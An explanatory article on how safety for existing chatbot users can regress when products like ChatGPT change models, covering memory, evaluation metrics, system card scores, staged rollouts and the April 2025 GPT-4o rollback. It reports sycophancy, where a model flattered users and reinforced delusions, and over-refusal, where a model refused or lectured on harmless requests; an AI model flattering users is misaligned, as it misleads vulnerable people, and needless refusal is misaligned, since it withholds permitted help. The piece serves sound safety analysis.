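# Safety regressions for existing users when a consumer AI product changes models

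## What changes and what stays when a chatbot gets a new model

A consumer chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, is an app in which people type messages and a large language model writes the replies. The companies replace that model every few months. Users keep their account, old conversations, habits and the notes the app has saved, but a different model now responds to them. A model change means any replacement or retraining of the model that answers the user, whether or not its name changes. An existing user is someone who already has conversations, saved notes or habits with the product when the model changes.

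New models usually score better on average, on safety tests as well as on everything else, but results can still get worse for some people. A safety regression is a rise in the rate of unsafe responses after a model change, for all users or for a defined group. Existing users are worth checking separately because many standard tests start from an empty conversation with no memories. Most of the public evidence comes from OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts of their own products, so on many points outsiders know only what the two companies chose to disclose.

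### The parts of the product

The model is only one part of a chatbot, and it is the only part that a model change always replaces.

| Part | What it is | At a model change |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The billions of numbers that turn incoming text into a reply | The company replaces them |
| System prompt | Instructions that the company puts ahead of every conversation | The company often rewrites it |
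| Custom instructions | Standing instructions that the user writes once | Stay |
| Stored memories | Information from earlier conversations that the product saves and supplies to the model in later ones | Stay |
| Open conversations | Chats that the user can return to and continue | Stay, but the new model writes the next reply |
| Safety classifiers | Separate programs that score messages or replies for signs of danger | Can stay, though the company may adjust them |
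| Router | Software that picks the model for each message | Can stay, with new models to pick from |

The model uses its weights to compute a probability for every possible next word or word fragment in a text, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

The system prompt is part of that text, though users don't normally see it. Anthropic publishes the system prompts of its Claude apps, with separate versions for different models. A company can change a chatbot's manner through the system prompt without changing the model's weights. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a system prompt update in January 2026 gave GPT-5.2 Instant a more conversational default personality. Such an update does not count as a model change, although users could notice it just as easily.

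A chatbot can also change when the company keeps the same model but adjusts its settings. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI reduced the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spends on a question before answering. It also reduced the "Extended" level by mistake and didn't restore it until February 4, so people who had chosen extended thinking got less of it for 25 days. A user who senses that the chatbot has changed can't tell which part of it changed.

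Safety classifiers can stay in place when the model they monitor is replaced, so they can be used to compare the old and new models by the same measure. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected a rise in content flags. Automated detection can also lead to action outside the chat. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for May 2026 describe an optional feature that lets the company alert a person the user has chosen if automated systems and trained reviewers find signs of a serious suicide risk.

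A router can change which model a user is talking to even when the menu stays the same. In 2025 OpenAI began sending sensitive parts of conversations, such as those showing acute distress, to its slower reasoning models. On October 3 of that year it announced a retrained GPT-5 Instant that handled distress as well as GPT-5 Thinking did, and said it would route those conversations to GPT-5 Instant instead, so a user in distress could get a different model that day.

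OpenAI has since cut back on routing. With GPT-5.2, it stopped automatically switching free users to a reasoning model, according to a copy of its announcement on devicebase, a site that collects product updates. In September 2026 it did the same for Plus and Pro subscribers, though ChatGPT can still switch models for safety, according to OpenAI's newest release notes (*ChatGPT — 更新紀錄*).

### One message, before and after

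A hypothetical user on ChatGPT's free plan opened her account in May 2024. In a conversation she began in April 2026, she writes that she has skipped her tablets for three days and asks whether she can just stop. She could send this message on May 4, the day before OpenAI started replacing GPT-5.3 Instant with GPT-5.5 Instant as ChatGPT's default model, or some weeks later, once the new model has reached her.

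Either way, the model gets much more than her message. The router settles which model will answer, and classifiers may score what she wrote. The product's software then joins the pieces it has on file into one long text, puts her new message at the end and passes the whole thing to the model. Products differ in the order and the wording, but the text looks roughly like this:

| Block of text | Before: GPT-5.3 Instant receives | After: GPT-5.5 Instant receives |
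|---|---|---|
| System prompt | OpenAI's instructions for GPT-5.3 Instant | OpenAI's instructions for GPT-5.5 Instant |
| Custom instructions | "Keep it short. Don't tell me to see a doctor every time." | The same |
| Stored memories | "Has taken sertraline since 2024. Finds that it makes her tired. Prefers direct answers." | The same |
| Conversation so far | Forty messages about sleep and work, half of them written by GPT-5.3 Instant | The same, word for word |
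| New message | "I've skipped my tablets for three days and feel fine. Can I just stop?" | The same |

The two columns hold identical text apart from the system prompt, but different weights turn that text into an answer. The old model wrote the twenty earlier replies that the new model receives in place of its own. Those replies make up half of the conversation prefix, which is the part of a conversation before the response being tested.

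Neither model stores any memory of her. A model's weights stay fixed while it answers, and it retains nothing after it replies. Even within one conversation, it can use earlier messages only because the software sends them again with each new one. A company may later train a new model on users' conversations if their settings allow it, but that is a separate process. Her two years of ChatGPT history are stored as text on OpenAI's servers, and the new model works from that text.

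### Who wrote the record

For much of ChatGPT's history, the model that answered users also helped save memory notes during conversations, so retraining it could change what the notes contained. OpenAI lists two such cases for GPT-4o. The September 2024 version was better at updating memory with key parts of a conversation, and the April 2025 version came with changes to when it saved memories. An account from 2024 may therefore hold notes from several versions of a model that has since been removed from the product.

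Besides using those notes, the software searches past chats for passages relevant to the new message and adds them to the text the model receives. Subscribers can also let ChatGPT use their files and a connected Gmail account. Since May 2026, users have been able to see a list of the memories, past chats and custom instructions used for a reply, though OpenAI warns that the list may not include every factor. "Fast answers", which ChatGPT gives to common factual questions, don't use memory or past chats, and neither do temporary chats unless the user chooses otherwise.

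The record also changes independently of the model. In June 2026 OpenAI began rolling out a system that updates memories automatically and shows them in a summary that the user can correct. Plus and Pro subscribers got twice the memory capacity. In July the limit on custom instructions for paying users rose from 1,500 to 5,000 characters. A model introduced in the autumn could therefore draw on a much larger record than its predecessor could in the spring.

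On May 5, 2026, OpenAI began rolling out GPT-5.5 Instant and also started giving Plus and Pro subscribers better search over their past chats. Stored memories can affect how safely a model answers. If the replies those subscribers received became less safe that week, a simple before-and-after comparison could not separate the effect of the new weights from that of the extra context.

### How a model changes under the same name

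Companies train a chatbot's model in stages. In pretraining, a program repeatedly adjusts the model's weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next word in an enormous body of text. This gives the model most of its knowledge but does not yet make it a usable assistant.

In fine-tuning, the company continues adjusting the model on a much smaller set of examples, such as well-written replies to typical requests. The model picks up a tone from them and a tendency to refuse certain requests.

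Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores instead of examples. The model writes replies, a grader scores them, and the program adjusts the weights to make replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. In reinforcement learning from user feedback, the scores come from users' reactions, such as thumbs-up clicks, or from a second model that predicts what users would prefer. Because this training favors whatever users reward, it can lead to sycophancy, where the model tells users what they want to hear instead of what is true or good for them.

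Retraining counts as a model change because any of the model's behaviors may shift, including those that matter for safety. A company can repeat the later stages of training whenever it likes and release the new weights under the old name, so users see the same label in the menu.

OpenAI changed GPT-4o several times while keeping its name. It lists updates in August, September and November 2024 and in January, March and April 2025. A subscriber who kept GPT-4o selected from July 2024 to the end of April 2025 therefore talked to about seven versions of it. In the August note, which began "Bug fixes and performance improvements", OpenAI admitted that it could not yet describe in detail how the replies differed. It said it was constantly adding good data, removing bad data and trying new methods based on user feedback and tests. The January update moved the model's training data cutoff from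 November 2023 to June 2024. OpenAI reversed the April update because of sycophancy, four days after announcing it.

OpenAI has continued this practice, updating GPT-5.2 Instant in February 2026, GPT-5.3 Instant in March, and GPT-5.5 Instant in both May and June. It does not always say whether an update involved new training. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an August update that gave Plus and Pro users a version with more reliable facts and more focused answers, under the same name. Outside developers can follow some of these changes. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that on the day of the August update, the company pointed "chat-latest", a fixed name developers can call, to a new version of the model.

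### How often users move

The default model is the one that answers anyone who has not picked another. In ChatGPT it has changed as follows:

| Date | Default model | For whom |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | Free users up to a limit, and subscribers |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | All logged-in users |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1 | Subscribers first, then free users |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | Subscribers first, then free users |
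| March 3, 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | All users |
| May 5, 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | All users |
| Week of August 6, 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna | Free and Go plans; Plus and Pro had GPT-5.6 Sol |
| October 7–8, 2026 | GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Sol for Plus, Pro and business plans, Luna for Free and Go |
| About November 24, 2026 | GPT-6.2 Sol | Reported as the default; OpenAI's release notes do not confirm it |

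OpenAI's release notes support the entries from March to October 2026. They also call GPT-5 the "new default for all logged-in users" in an undated entry. They have no launch entries for GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.2, which OpenAI announced separately.

The last row has the weakest support. On November 17, OpenAI introduced GPT-6.2 only in Work and Codex, the parts of ChatGPT for longer tasks and programming, and said regular Chat would keep its existing models. A week later, *OpenAI Brings GPT-6.2 to ChatGPT's Main Chat Tab* (Levytam, 2026) reported that a version tuned for Chat was rolling out. OpenAI's help article *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* confirms that the update includes the Instant and Thinking options. But the claim that the model is the default comes from a Spanish news site, in Qué!'s *OpenAI jubila GPT-5.6 y pone a GPT-6.2 Sol por defecto* (2026), and OpenAI's release notes up to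 November 30 have no entry for GPT-6.2 in Chat.

If that row is right, GPT-4o was the default for about fifteen months, and OpenAI has since replaced the default every ten weeks on average.

Free users generally move to a new model when it becomes the default. Subscribers can keep the old model for a while, usually 90 days after its successor appears, before OpenAI moves them too. When GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT in March 2026, existing conversations continued automatically on GPT-5.3 Instant or on the Thinking or Pro version of GPT-5.4. Conversations with GPT-5.2 moved to GPT-5.5 in June. Projects and custom GPTs, which are tailored chatbots that users build, also move to the newer model, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. GPT-5.5 was due to leave ChatGPT on October 14 (Jin, 2026, *Новую GPT-5.5 уже отправляют на пенсию. Модель исчезнет из ChatGPT 14 октября*). GPT-5.6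 is to follow on December 23, and some users have complained that its replacement is worse (Blake, 2026, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*).

The longer a user stays on an old model, the bigger the change when they finally switch. A subscriber who used GPT-4o until it left ChatGPT in February 2026 skipped GPT-5 and GPT-5.1.

The table also undercounts model changes because, for much of this period, OpenAI moved users who reached their message limit to a smaller fallback model, which it replaced on a separate schedule. GPT-4.1 mini replaced GPT-4o mini as the fallback in May 2025, and newer fallbacks followed in April and July 2026. The recent ones did not appear in the model menu. A free user could get replies from two models in one conversation without choosing either.

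Between June 2024 and September 2025, Claude's users saw more changes of model name than ChatGPT's users did, but fewer disclosed model updates. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet to its free users in June 2024 and replaced it that October with an upgraded model of the same name. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed in February 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 in May and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, making four replacements in fifteen months, three of them with a new name. Over the same period, ChatGPT's default model changed its name once, from GPT-4o to GPT-5, but OpenAI had updated GPT-4o at least six times before that.

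## What counts as a safety regression for an existing user

To find out whether one of these model changes made ChatGPT less safe for a group of users, OpenAI would have to compare how the old and new models respond to the same people. For a group g, the regression is

> regression(g) = U(new, g) − U(old, g)

where U is the share of a model's responses that are unsafe when it works from the histories of the people in g: their memories, custom instructions and earlier conversations. The group can be everyone with an account, or only people with a stored memory about an illness, or people in conversations longer than a hundred messages. A positive number means the new model is less safe for them. If U rises from 1% to 3%, the regression is two percentage points.

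A fair comparison tests both models on the same conversation histories and scores them with the same grader. Comparing live replies from before and after a launch would also capture changes in what people were asking about, and using a stricter grader for the newer model would make it look worse.

### Three ways to end up worse off

Consider again the hypothetical user who has skipped her sertraline for three days and asks whether she can just stop.

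If the new model tells anyone who asks this that stopping is fine, it has become worse for everyone, and a test that starts from an empty conversation would catch the problem.

Or the new model might warn a stranger but not her, because her custom instructions tell it to be brief and not to send her to a doctor every time. A test with an empty conversation would miss this, so a developer has to run both models with and without users' histories. Suppose the unsafe rate goes from 2% to 3% without histories, and from 2% to 6% with them. One point of the four-point rise is then general, and the other three depend on the histories.

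The change itself could also harm her, even if the new model's warning is as good as the old one's. Perhaps the old model always put its warnings first, so she got used to reading only the opening line, and the new model puts them last. Or perhaps she was attached to the old model and is distressed by its removal. The formula misses both problems, because a grader who sees only the new model's replies would pass those replies. To find them, a developer would have to look at what users do after the switch.

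### Why the average misleads

Suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 users. The old model fails 10,000 of them and the new one fails 8,000, so the unsafe rate falls from 1.0% to 0.8% and the company can truthfully announce a safer model. But the old model had served 5,000 of those 8,000 people safely:

| | New model safe | New model unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model safe | 985,000 | 5,000 | 990,000 |
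| Old model unsafe | 7,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| Total | 992,000 | 8,000 | 1,000,000 |

The 5,000 are newly failing cases, which the old model handled safely and the new one does not. The overall change is newly failing cases minus newly fixed ones, here 5,000 − 7,000 = −2,000. An update that fixed 2,000 cases and broke none would produce the same totals, as would one that fixed 10,000 and broke 8,000.

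The company shouldn't necessarily cancel the update, since that would leave 7,000 people with unsafe responses to spare 5,000. But it would want to know who the 5,000 are. Suppose 50,000 of the users have long, emotional histories, and the number of them who get unsafe responses rises from 500 to 1,500. Their unsafe rate rises from 1% to 3%, while the rate for all users still falls to 0.8%. The company could fix that problem before releasing the update, or keep those users on the old model for longer.

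A chatbot picks its words partly at random, so the same model can answer the same message safely on Monday and unsafely on Tuesday. This makes regressions harder to count. If a model failed each user with a probability of 1% and the company ran it twice, about 9,900 of every million users would appear to be new failures even though nothing had changed. The 5,000 users in the example are a real loss only if the old model would reliably have answered them safely. To check that, a developer has to draw several replies from each model for each case and see how often the old model gives both safe and unsafe replies to the same case.

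### Negative flips

*Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal et al., 2019) studied people who make decisions with an AI system's advice. They learn where the system tends to go wrong and overrule it there. An update can make the system more accurate on average but introduce errors where its users have learned to trust it, so that the person and system together do worse. The paper proposed a compatibility score, the share of cases the old model got right that the new one also gets right. In the example above, the score is 985,000 out of 990,000, or 99.5%.

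In *Positive-Congruent Training* (2021), Sijie Yan and colleagues called the newly wrong cases "negative flips". They worked on image classifiers and counted flips as a share of all cases, which gives 0.5% in the example. They also trained new models to stay close to the old model on cases the old model had got right. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (Yuqing Xie and colleagues, 2021) found the same problem in language models that classify text.

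An image classifier's answer is right or wrong, and the classifier has no history with its user. A chatbot's developer must first decide what counts as unsafe, then choose which conversation history to put before the question. Bansal and colleagues' point about trust still applies directly to chatbots, including to the user who reads only the first line.

### What OpenAI's scores measure

OpenAI publishes its safety results in system cards, which report a model's safety tests at release. Most of these tests are offline evaluations, meaning they use fixed or simulated conversations with no live user. The model under test replies to each conversation in a set, and another language model checks whether the reply breaks OpenAI's policy. The main score, "not_unsafe", is the share of replies that pass, so a score of 0.923 means that 7.7% failed. That 7.7% is the U in the formula only for people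 whose histories resemble the test conversations.

Few people's conversations resemble the ones in these test sets. OpenAI built the sets from difficult examples of real use, focused on cases its existing models handled badly, because its models had scored almost perfectly on an earlier, easier set. The company warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. A model that fails 7.7% of such a set might fail a tiny fraction of one percent of everyday conversations.

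This way of choosing cases also biases the comparison in favor of the new model. If a developer collects conversations that the old model failed, the old model is bound to score badly on them and the new one will probably look better. Such a set also contains few conversations that the old model handled well, and those are the only ones that can newly fail. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains an extreme example from a test of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model to do what it should refuse. On high-risk biology prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% of the time and GPT-6 Astra refused 97.3% of the time. OpenAI notes that the low scores of earlier models are expected, since the prompts were designed to defeat them.

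The score also does not measure unnecessary refusals. A model that refused every request would score close to 1.000, so a fall in "not_unsafe" can result partly from making the model more useful.

### GPT-5 and GPT-5.1

OpenAI wrote its tests for mental health and emotional reliance after the August 2025 version of GPT-5 became the default. The mental health test covers replies to people who show signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. The emotional reliance test covers replies that encourage unhealthy dependence on the chatbot or attachment to it. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the August version scored 0.273 on mental health and 0.507 on emotional reliance, and the October 3 update scored 0.926 and 0.976.

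For about seven weeks, then, the default model would have failed almost three quarters of a test that OpenAI hadn't published yet. Some of that gap comes from building the test around existing models' failures. Even so, OpenAI says that the October update cut unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65–80%, and scores rose in twelve of the addendum's thirteen categories. The exception was extremism, which slipped from 0.933 to 0.925. Existing users very likely got a safer model in October. The addendum has no GPT-4o scores, so it can't show whether they got a less safe one in August, when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o.

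GPT-5.1 followed in November. Its Instant version beat the August model on every test but did slightly worse than the October one on mental health, emotional reliance, sexual content and violent content. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) also has early online measurements, which score a model's responses to live users. OpenAI took them during an A/B test, in which randomly chosen users get the new model and others keep the old one. The online and offline results did not always agree:

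| GPT-5.1 against its predecessor | Offline evaluation | Online measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Instant, mental health | Slightly worse | Slightly better, low confidence |
| Instant, emotional reliance | Slightly worse | Worse, low confidence |
| Thinking, mental health | Better | Slightly better, low confidence |
| Thinking, emotional reliance | Slightly worse | Better, high confidence |

Low confidence is unavoidable when bad replies are rare and the test is small. If one conversation in 50,000 goes wrong with the old model, a trial with 500,000 conversations per model will include about ten failures from the old model. A 30% rise with the new model would add three, which is about as much as the count varies by chance.

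But noise can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI had high confidence in the online improvement for GPT-5.1 Thinking. The two methods also use different conversations. The offline ones are close to a worst case. OpenAI describes them as typically very long and already containing bad replies from past models. Both results could therefore be right, since a model might do better in ordinary chats but worse in long, troubled ones. The online average would then improve even as the product became less safe for a small group of existing users with the longest and most difficult histories.

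### GPT-5.3 Instant and the correction for over-caution

In March 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant, which scored lower than GPT-5.2 Instant on several safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that the self-harm score fell from 0.923 to 0.895, as the unsafe share rose from 7.7% to 10.5%. The sexual content score fell from 0.926 to 0.866, as the unsafe share rose from 7.4% to 13.4%. OpenAI called both changes regressions. It gave less weight to declines for graphic violence (0.852 to 0.781) and help with violent crime (0.965 to 0.926), which had low statistical significance. The score for help with nonviolent crime improved from 0.832 to 0.921.

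OpenAI said the new model's average score in the table was above GPT-5.1 Instant's and below GPT-5.2 Instant's. An unweighted average of the eight categories puts it slightly below both, at 0.905 compared with 0.909 for GPT-5.1 Instant and 0.916 for GPT-5.2 Instant. OpenAI presumably weighted the categories differently, perhaps by the number of conversations in each. Neither average shows whether the new model is less safe for a user who writes about self-harm.

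HealthBench, a set of 5,000 realistic health conversations that each have their own marking criteria, provides a sharper example. GPT-5.3 Instant scored 54.1% overall, only 1.3 points lower than its predecessor, but its score on the criteria for emergencies dropped by 10.1 points. Those criteria include when to ask for more information before sending someone to get help. The model did better at asking for missing information in general.

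OpenAI meant this model to correct over-caution. *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), the launch announcement, says users had found GPT-5.2 Instant preachy and too quick to refuse. When asked for help with the trajectory of a long-distance archery shot, the old model opened with a long account of what it couldn't help with, while the new one asked for the weight of the arrow. If OpenAI loosened the model's refusals in general, some of the lost points may be replies in which GPT-5.2 Instant had been safe only because it refused so much. The card has no score for needless refusals, so nobody outside OpenAI can weigh the lost points against any reduction in them.

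OpenAI also reported seeing no increase in bad self-harm responses in live tests, and promised to investigate why the offline and online results differed. This is reassuring for the average user, but it is weaker evidence about the few who discuss self-harm at length. OpenAI gave no rate, sample size or margin of error, so readers can't tell whether there was no increase or the test was too small to detect one.

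### Simulated users

The same card introduced tests in which the model holds a whole conversation with a realistic but adversarial simulated user. In the older tests, the model writes one reply to a fixed conversation. In the new ones, each user message depends on what the model has just written, so if the model gives way a little, the conversation can go further in that direction. A grader checks every reply, and the score is the share of replies that comply with policy.

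GPT-5.3 Instant scored 0.985 on mental health (down from 1.000), 0.992 on emotional reliance (up from 0.952) and 0.911 on self-harm (down from 0.920). These scores are shares of replies, so they make long conversations look safer than they are. At the self-harm failure rate of 8.9%, the chance of at least one failure in twenty replies is about 84% if failures are independent. Real failures probably cluster in the same conversations, which would lower the figure, but OpenAI doesn't give the share of conversations with a failure.

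These tests suit people who have long conversations, as many existing users do, but they are less suited to the moment of a model change. The model under test writes all of the assistant's replies, whereas a user who returns to an old chat brings replies from the previous model. OpenAI's description also doesn't mention stored memories. And because the simulated user responds differently to each model, the conversations diverge, so a developer can't point to one conversation that the old model handled safely and the new one didn't. At best, the developer can compare how the two models did with the same simulated person.

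### GPT-5.5 Instant and the cases that flipped

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) has the most useful comparison so far, with four generations of the model in one table. Converted from "not_unsafe" scores into the percentage of replies that failed, some of the results for the Instant models are as follows (lower is better):

| Test | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.3 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
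| Nonviolent crime | 9.3% | 5.3% | 7.3% | 4.3% |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 1.9% | 0.0% | 5.7% |
| Hate | 7.7% | 14.8% | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| Self-harm | 16.4% | 6.4% | 11.6% | 12.2% |
| Gore | 15.6% | 23.4% | 13.3% | 29.7%* |
| Sexual content | 6.8% | 6.0% | 14.3% | 19.4%* |
| Simulated users: mental health | 18.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Simulated users: emotional reliance | 2.4% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 3.7% |
| Simulated users: self-harm | 15.8% | 2.4% | 7.6% | 8.7% |

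The asterisks mark statistically significant changes from GPT-5.3 Instant on the fixed conversations, which OpenAI found with an exact paired McNemar test. Like a count of negative flips, the test uses only conversations that flipped, meaning the two models got different results. If the models are equally safe, flips for the worse and for the better should be about equally common. Suppose ten conversations flip, eight for the worse and two for the better. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance 11% of the time if the models were equally safe, so the change would get no asterisk, even though eight conversations newly fail.

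The test requires the number of cases that changed from pass to fail and from fail to pass, so OpenAI has a count of newly failing cases for every category. The card includes only the asterisks, not these counts.

In the extremism row, GPT-5.3 Instant had a perfect score, so outsiders can tell that every conversation GPT-5.5 Instant failed was a new failure. The scores are consistent with three failures in 53 conversations, though OpenAI doesn't give the size of the set. If only three results changed, all three could get worse by chance often enough that the change gets no asterisk for statistical significance. With sets this small, "not statistically significant" is weak evidence that nothing got worse. The same applies to the simulated-user test of emotional reliance, where the share of unsafe replies rose from 0.5% to 3.7%. OpenAI said that this increase was not significant either, and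 that live tests had shown no increase in bad responses for self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. It again promised to investigate the disparity.

Users may not experience the full effect of the significant falls, because OpenAI tests the model alone, without the safeguards around it. OpenAI says a further safeguard is meant to keep graphic erotic content from reaching users. OpenAI also restricts gore for people it believes to be under 18.

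The asterisks mark comparisons with GPT-5.3 Instant, but not everyone moved from that model. For anyone who went straight from GPT-5.2 Instant to GPT-5.5 Instant in June, the relevant comparison is between those two models. The unsafe share nearly doubled on self-harm, from 6.4% to 12.2%, and more than tripled on sexual content, from 6.0% to 19.4%. Even if each model is "comparable" to the one before it, the small differences can add up to a large one for a user who skips a version.

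These scores also vary from card to card. GPT-5.1 Instant scored 0.874 for self-harm in the March card and 0.836 in the May card. That difference is larger than the drop OpenAI reported in March between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3 Instant. OpenAI attributes such shifts to later versions of the models and ordinary variation in the tests, so scores are best compared within a single card.

### GPT-6 and GPT-6.2

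With GPT-6, OpenAI changed the main score's name to "safe completion rate" and extended it to cover the model's actions as well as its words. OpenAI warned that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable, so there is no continuous series from August 2025, when the score was 0.273, to the present.

OpenAI's main result concerns GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model when released in September 2026. The company's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra did as well as Sol or better in every category of the hard prompts, and it improved on all three simulated-user tests. It also refused fewer harmless requests, so the gain did not come from over-caution.

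However, the GPT-6 models that became ChatGPT's defaults were Sol and Luna, and OpenAI reported more modest results for them. The September versions performed about as well as their GPT-5.6 counterparts on the hard prompts and with simulated users, with no statistically significant declines. In other tests, Sol's safety score on the most dangerous biology requests rose from 0.943 to 0.998, but scores on cybersecurity requests from real chats fell from 0.983 to 0.957 for Sol and from 0.986 to 0.951 for Luna. OpenAI also cautions that some of Luna's higher jailbreak scores may come from refusing more requests overall, including legitimate ones.

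One test in the Astra card comes closest to the situation of an existing user. It uses conversations about self-harm and violence in which the danger isn't clear from any single message. OpenAI ran them with and without "safety context", a safeguard that combines warning signs from across a user's conversations. Astra improved on every set. These gains are evidence of how the product handles a history of warning signs, but not of how it handles a history made up of another model's replies.

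Results for one version of a model may not hold for another version with the same name. For example, GPT-5 Instant's mental health score rose from 0.273 to 0.926 between August and October 2025. OpenAI updated Sol and Luna on October 7, and its *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) covers the updated models and adds a test called MentalHealthBench to the earlier ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated November 17, about a week before the reported rollout of a GPT-6.2 version tuned for Chat.

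### An outside comparison

Outsiders have begun to make such comparisons. In August 2026 Transluce, an independent research lab, published results for 77 variants of models released between May 2024 and July 2026. The variants talked to the same 157 simulated users, many designed as difficult edge cases, in more than 50,000 conversations about suicidal thoughts, psychosis and mania. Automated judges scored 14 kinds of behavior that Transluce defined with over 30 clinical experts.

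Safety has improved over the long term. GPT-4o, Anthropic's Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in 69–82% of conversations, compared with about 2–36% for the newest models. Transluce found almost no cases in which the newer models endorsed or facilitated suicide. The remaining problems tended to arise when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task, such as drafting a farewell note to loved ones.

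Transluce tested every model with the same simulated people and released the transcripts, so anyone could count the newly failing cases. The count would be only a rough guide for people who used GPT-4o in ChatGPT, because by the time of the study Transluce could reach that model only through the API, without the software and safeguards that had surrounded it in the app.

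## Staged rollouts and live comparison tests

Outsiders can send test conversations to a model, but only the company can observe it in the company's own app, with real accounts, memories and safeguards. A staged rollout lets the company do this before full release by giving the model to a small share of users, then to more if measurements look good. An A/B test also compares these users with others who keep the old model over the same period. OpenAI used both methods in April 2025 and still released a version of GPT-4o that it withdrew within days.

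### From employees to everyone

A new model normally has to do well on offline evaluations before employees try it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a "vibe check", in which experienced designers of the chatbot's behavior spend a lot of time talking to each candidate. Employees can notice an odd tone that no test measures, but they know how chatbots work, and few are likely to depend on one for comfort.

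Opt-in testers come next. They send useful, detailed complaints, but they tend to be enthusiasts. Someone who talks to the chatbot every night about a divorce probably won't sign up to test software.

Then software randomly picks a small share of accounts, say 1%, and sends their messages to the new model. It assigns whole accounts instead of single messages, so each person stays with one model. This is the first stage that properly covers existing users, because a random sample includes people with years of saved memories and very long conversations in about the same proportion as the whole user base.

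If nothing looks wrong, the company raises the share, for example to 10%, then 50%, then 100%. It pauses at each level to watch error rates, complaints, thumbs-down clicks and flags from safety classifiers. If something does look wrong, it rolls the update back, sending everyone's messages to the old model again. The pauses protect people only if they last long enough for a problem to appear. Deciding beforehand what result would stop the rollout also helps, because a team that has worked on an update for months will be tempted to explain away a bad number.

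A rollback restores the old weights but leaves the withdrawn model's replies in users' conversations. The old model then continues those conversations with the replies in its context.

A staged rollout that starts with a small random share of users can also serve as an A/B test if the company measures a matching group that keeps the old model. Without that group, the company can only compare results before and after the change, and a rise in complaints might come from exam season rather than the new model.

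A staged rollout is good at catching sudden, obvious faults while few people have the model. Monitoring can still catch such faults after release, as it did with the version of o4-mini that OpenAI withdrew in June 2025. An A/B test can detect much smaller differences, such as a 2% rise in thumbs-down clicks, if they involve something common that the company measures.

These stages partly follow OpenAI's own description, which gives no percentages. Anthropic, Google, Meta and Character.AI may order or size theirs differently.

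### What went into the April 2025 update

OpenAI says that for each GPT-4o update, its researchers tested many small training adjustments separately, merged them into one model, and then evaluated that model for launch. The candidate changes for the April 2025 update included better use of user feedback, better use of memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial on its own.

One of the changes in the April update was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores a model's replies on several things, such as whether they are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them, and weights each score. The thumbs signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but it can also favor agreeable replies. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward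 signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how changes that look harmless separately can do this. A user asks about a weak business plan. An honest reply scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on the expected thumbs rating, while a flattering reply scores 6 on the main signal and 9 on the thumbs rating.

| Weight on main signal and on thumbs | Honest reply | Flattering reply | Training favors |
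|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 7.4 | 6.6 | Honest |
| 70% and 30% | 7.1 | 6.9 | Honest |
| 60% and 40% | 6.8 | 7.2 | Flattering |

If two changes each move ten points of weight away from the main signal, a developer who tests them separately will see the honest reply win both times, but the flattering reply will win when both changes are in place. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and added that memory had made the sycophancy worse in some cases.

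### Good results and uneasy testers

The fullest outside account is *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers made many versions of the update and chose the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety for an A/B test. Users preferred the replies from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees.

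The offline evaluations OpenAI ran before release also looked good, but none tracked sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users seeking dangerous help, although OpenAI also checked answers about subjects such as suicide and health. Its researchers were studying emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

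OpenAI already had a written rule against sycophancy in its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that it was concerning for OpenAI to deploy a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones the company wanted.

The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says that some expert testers felt the model's behavior was "slightly off", but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. Some testers, it says, were more concerned about the change in tone and style. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The accounts could both be true if that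 discussion took place outside the formal test, and OpenAI says it had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while. Even so, the Times account makes it harder to explain the launch by saying that nobody had identified the problem.

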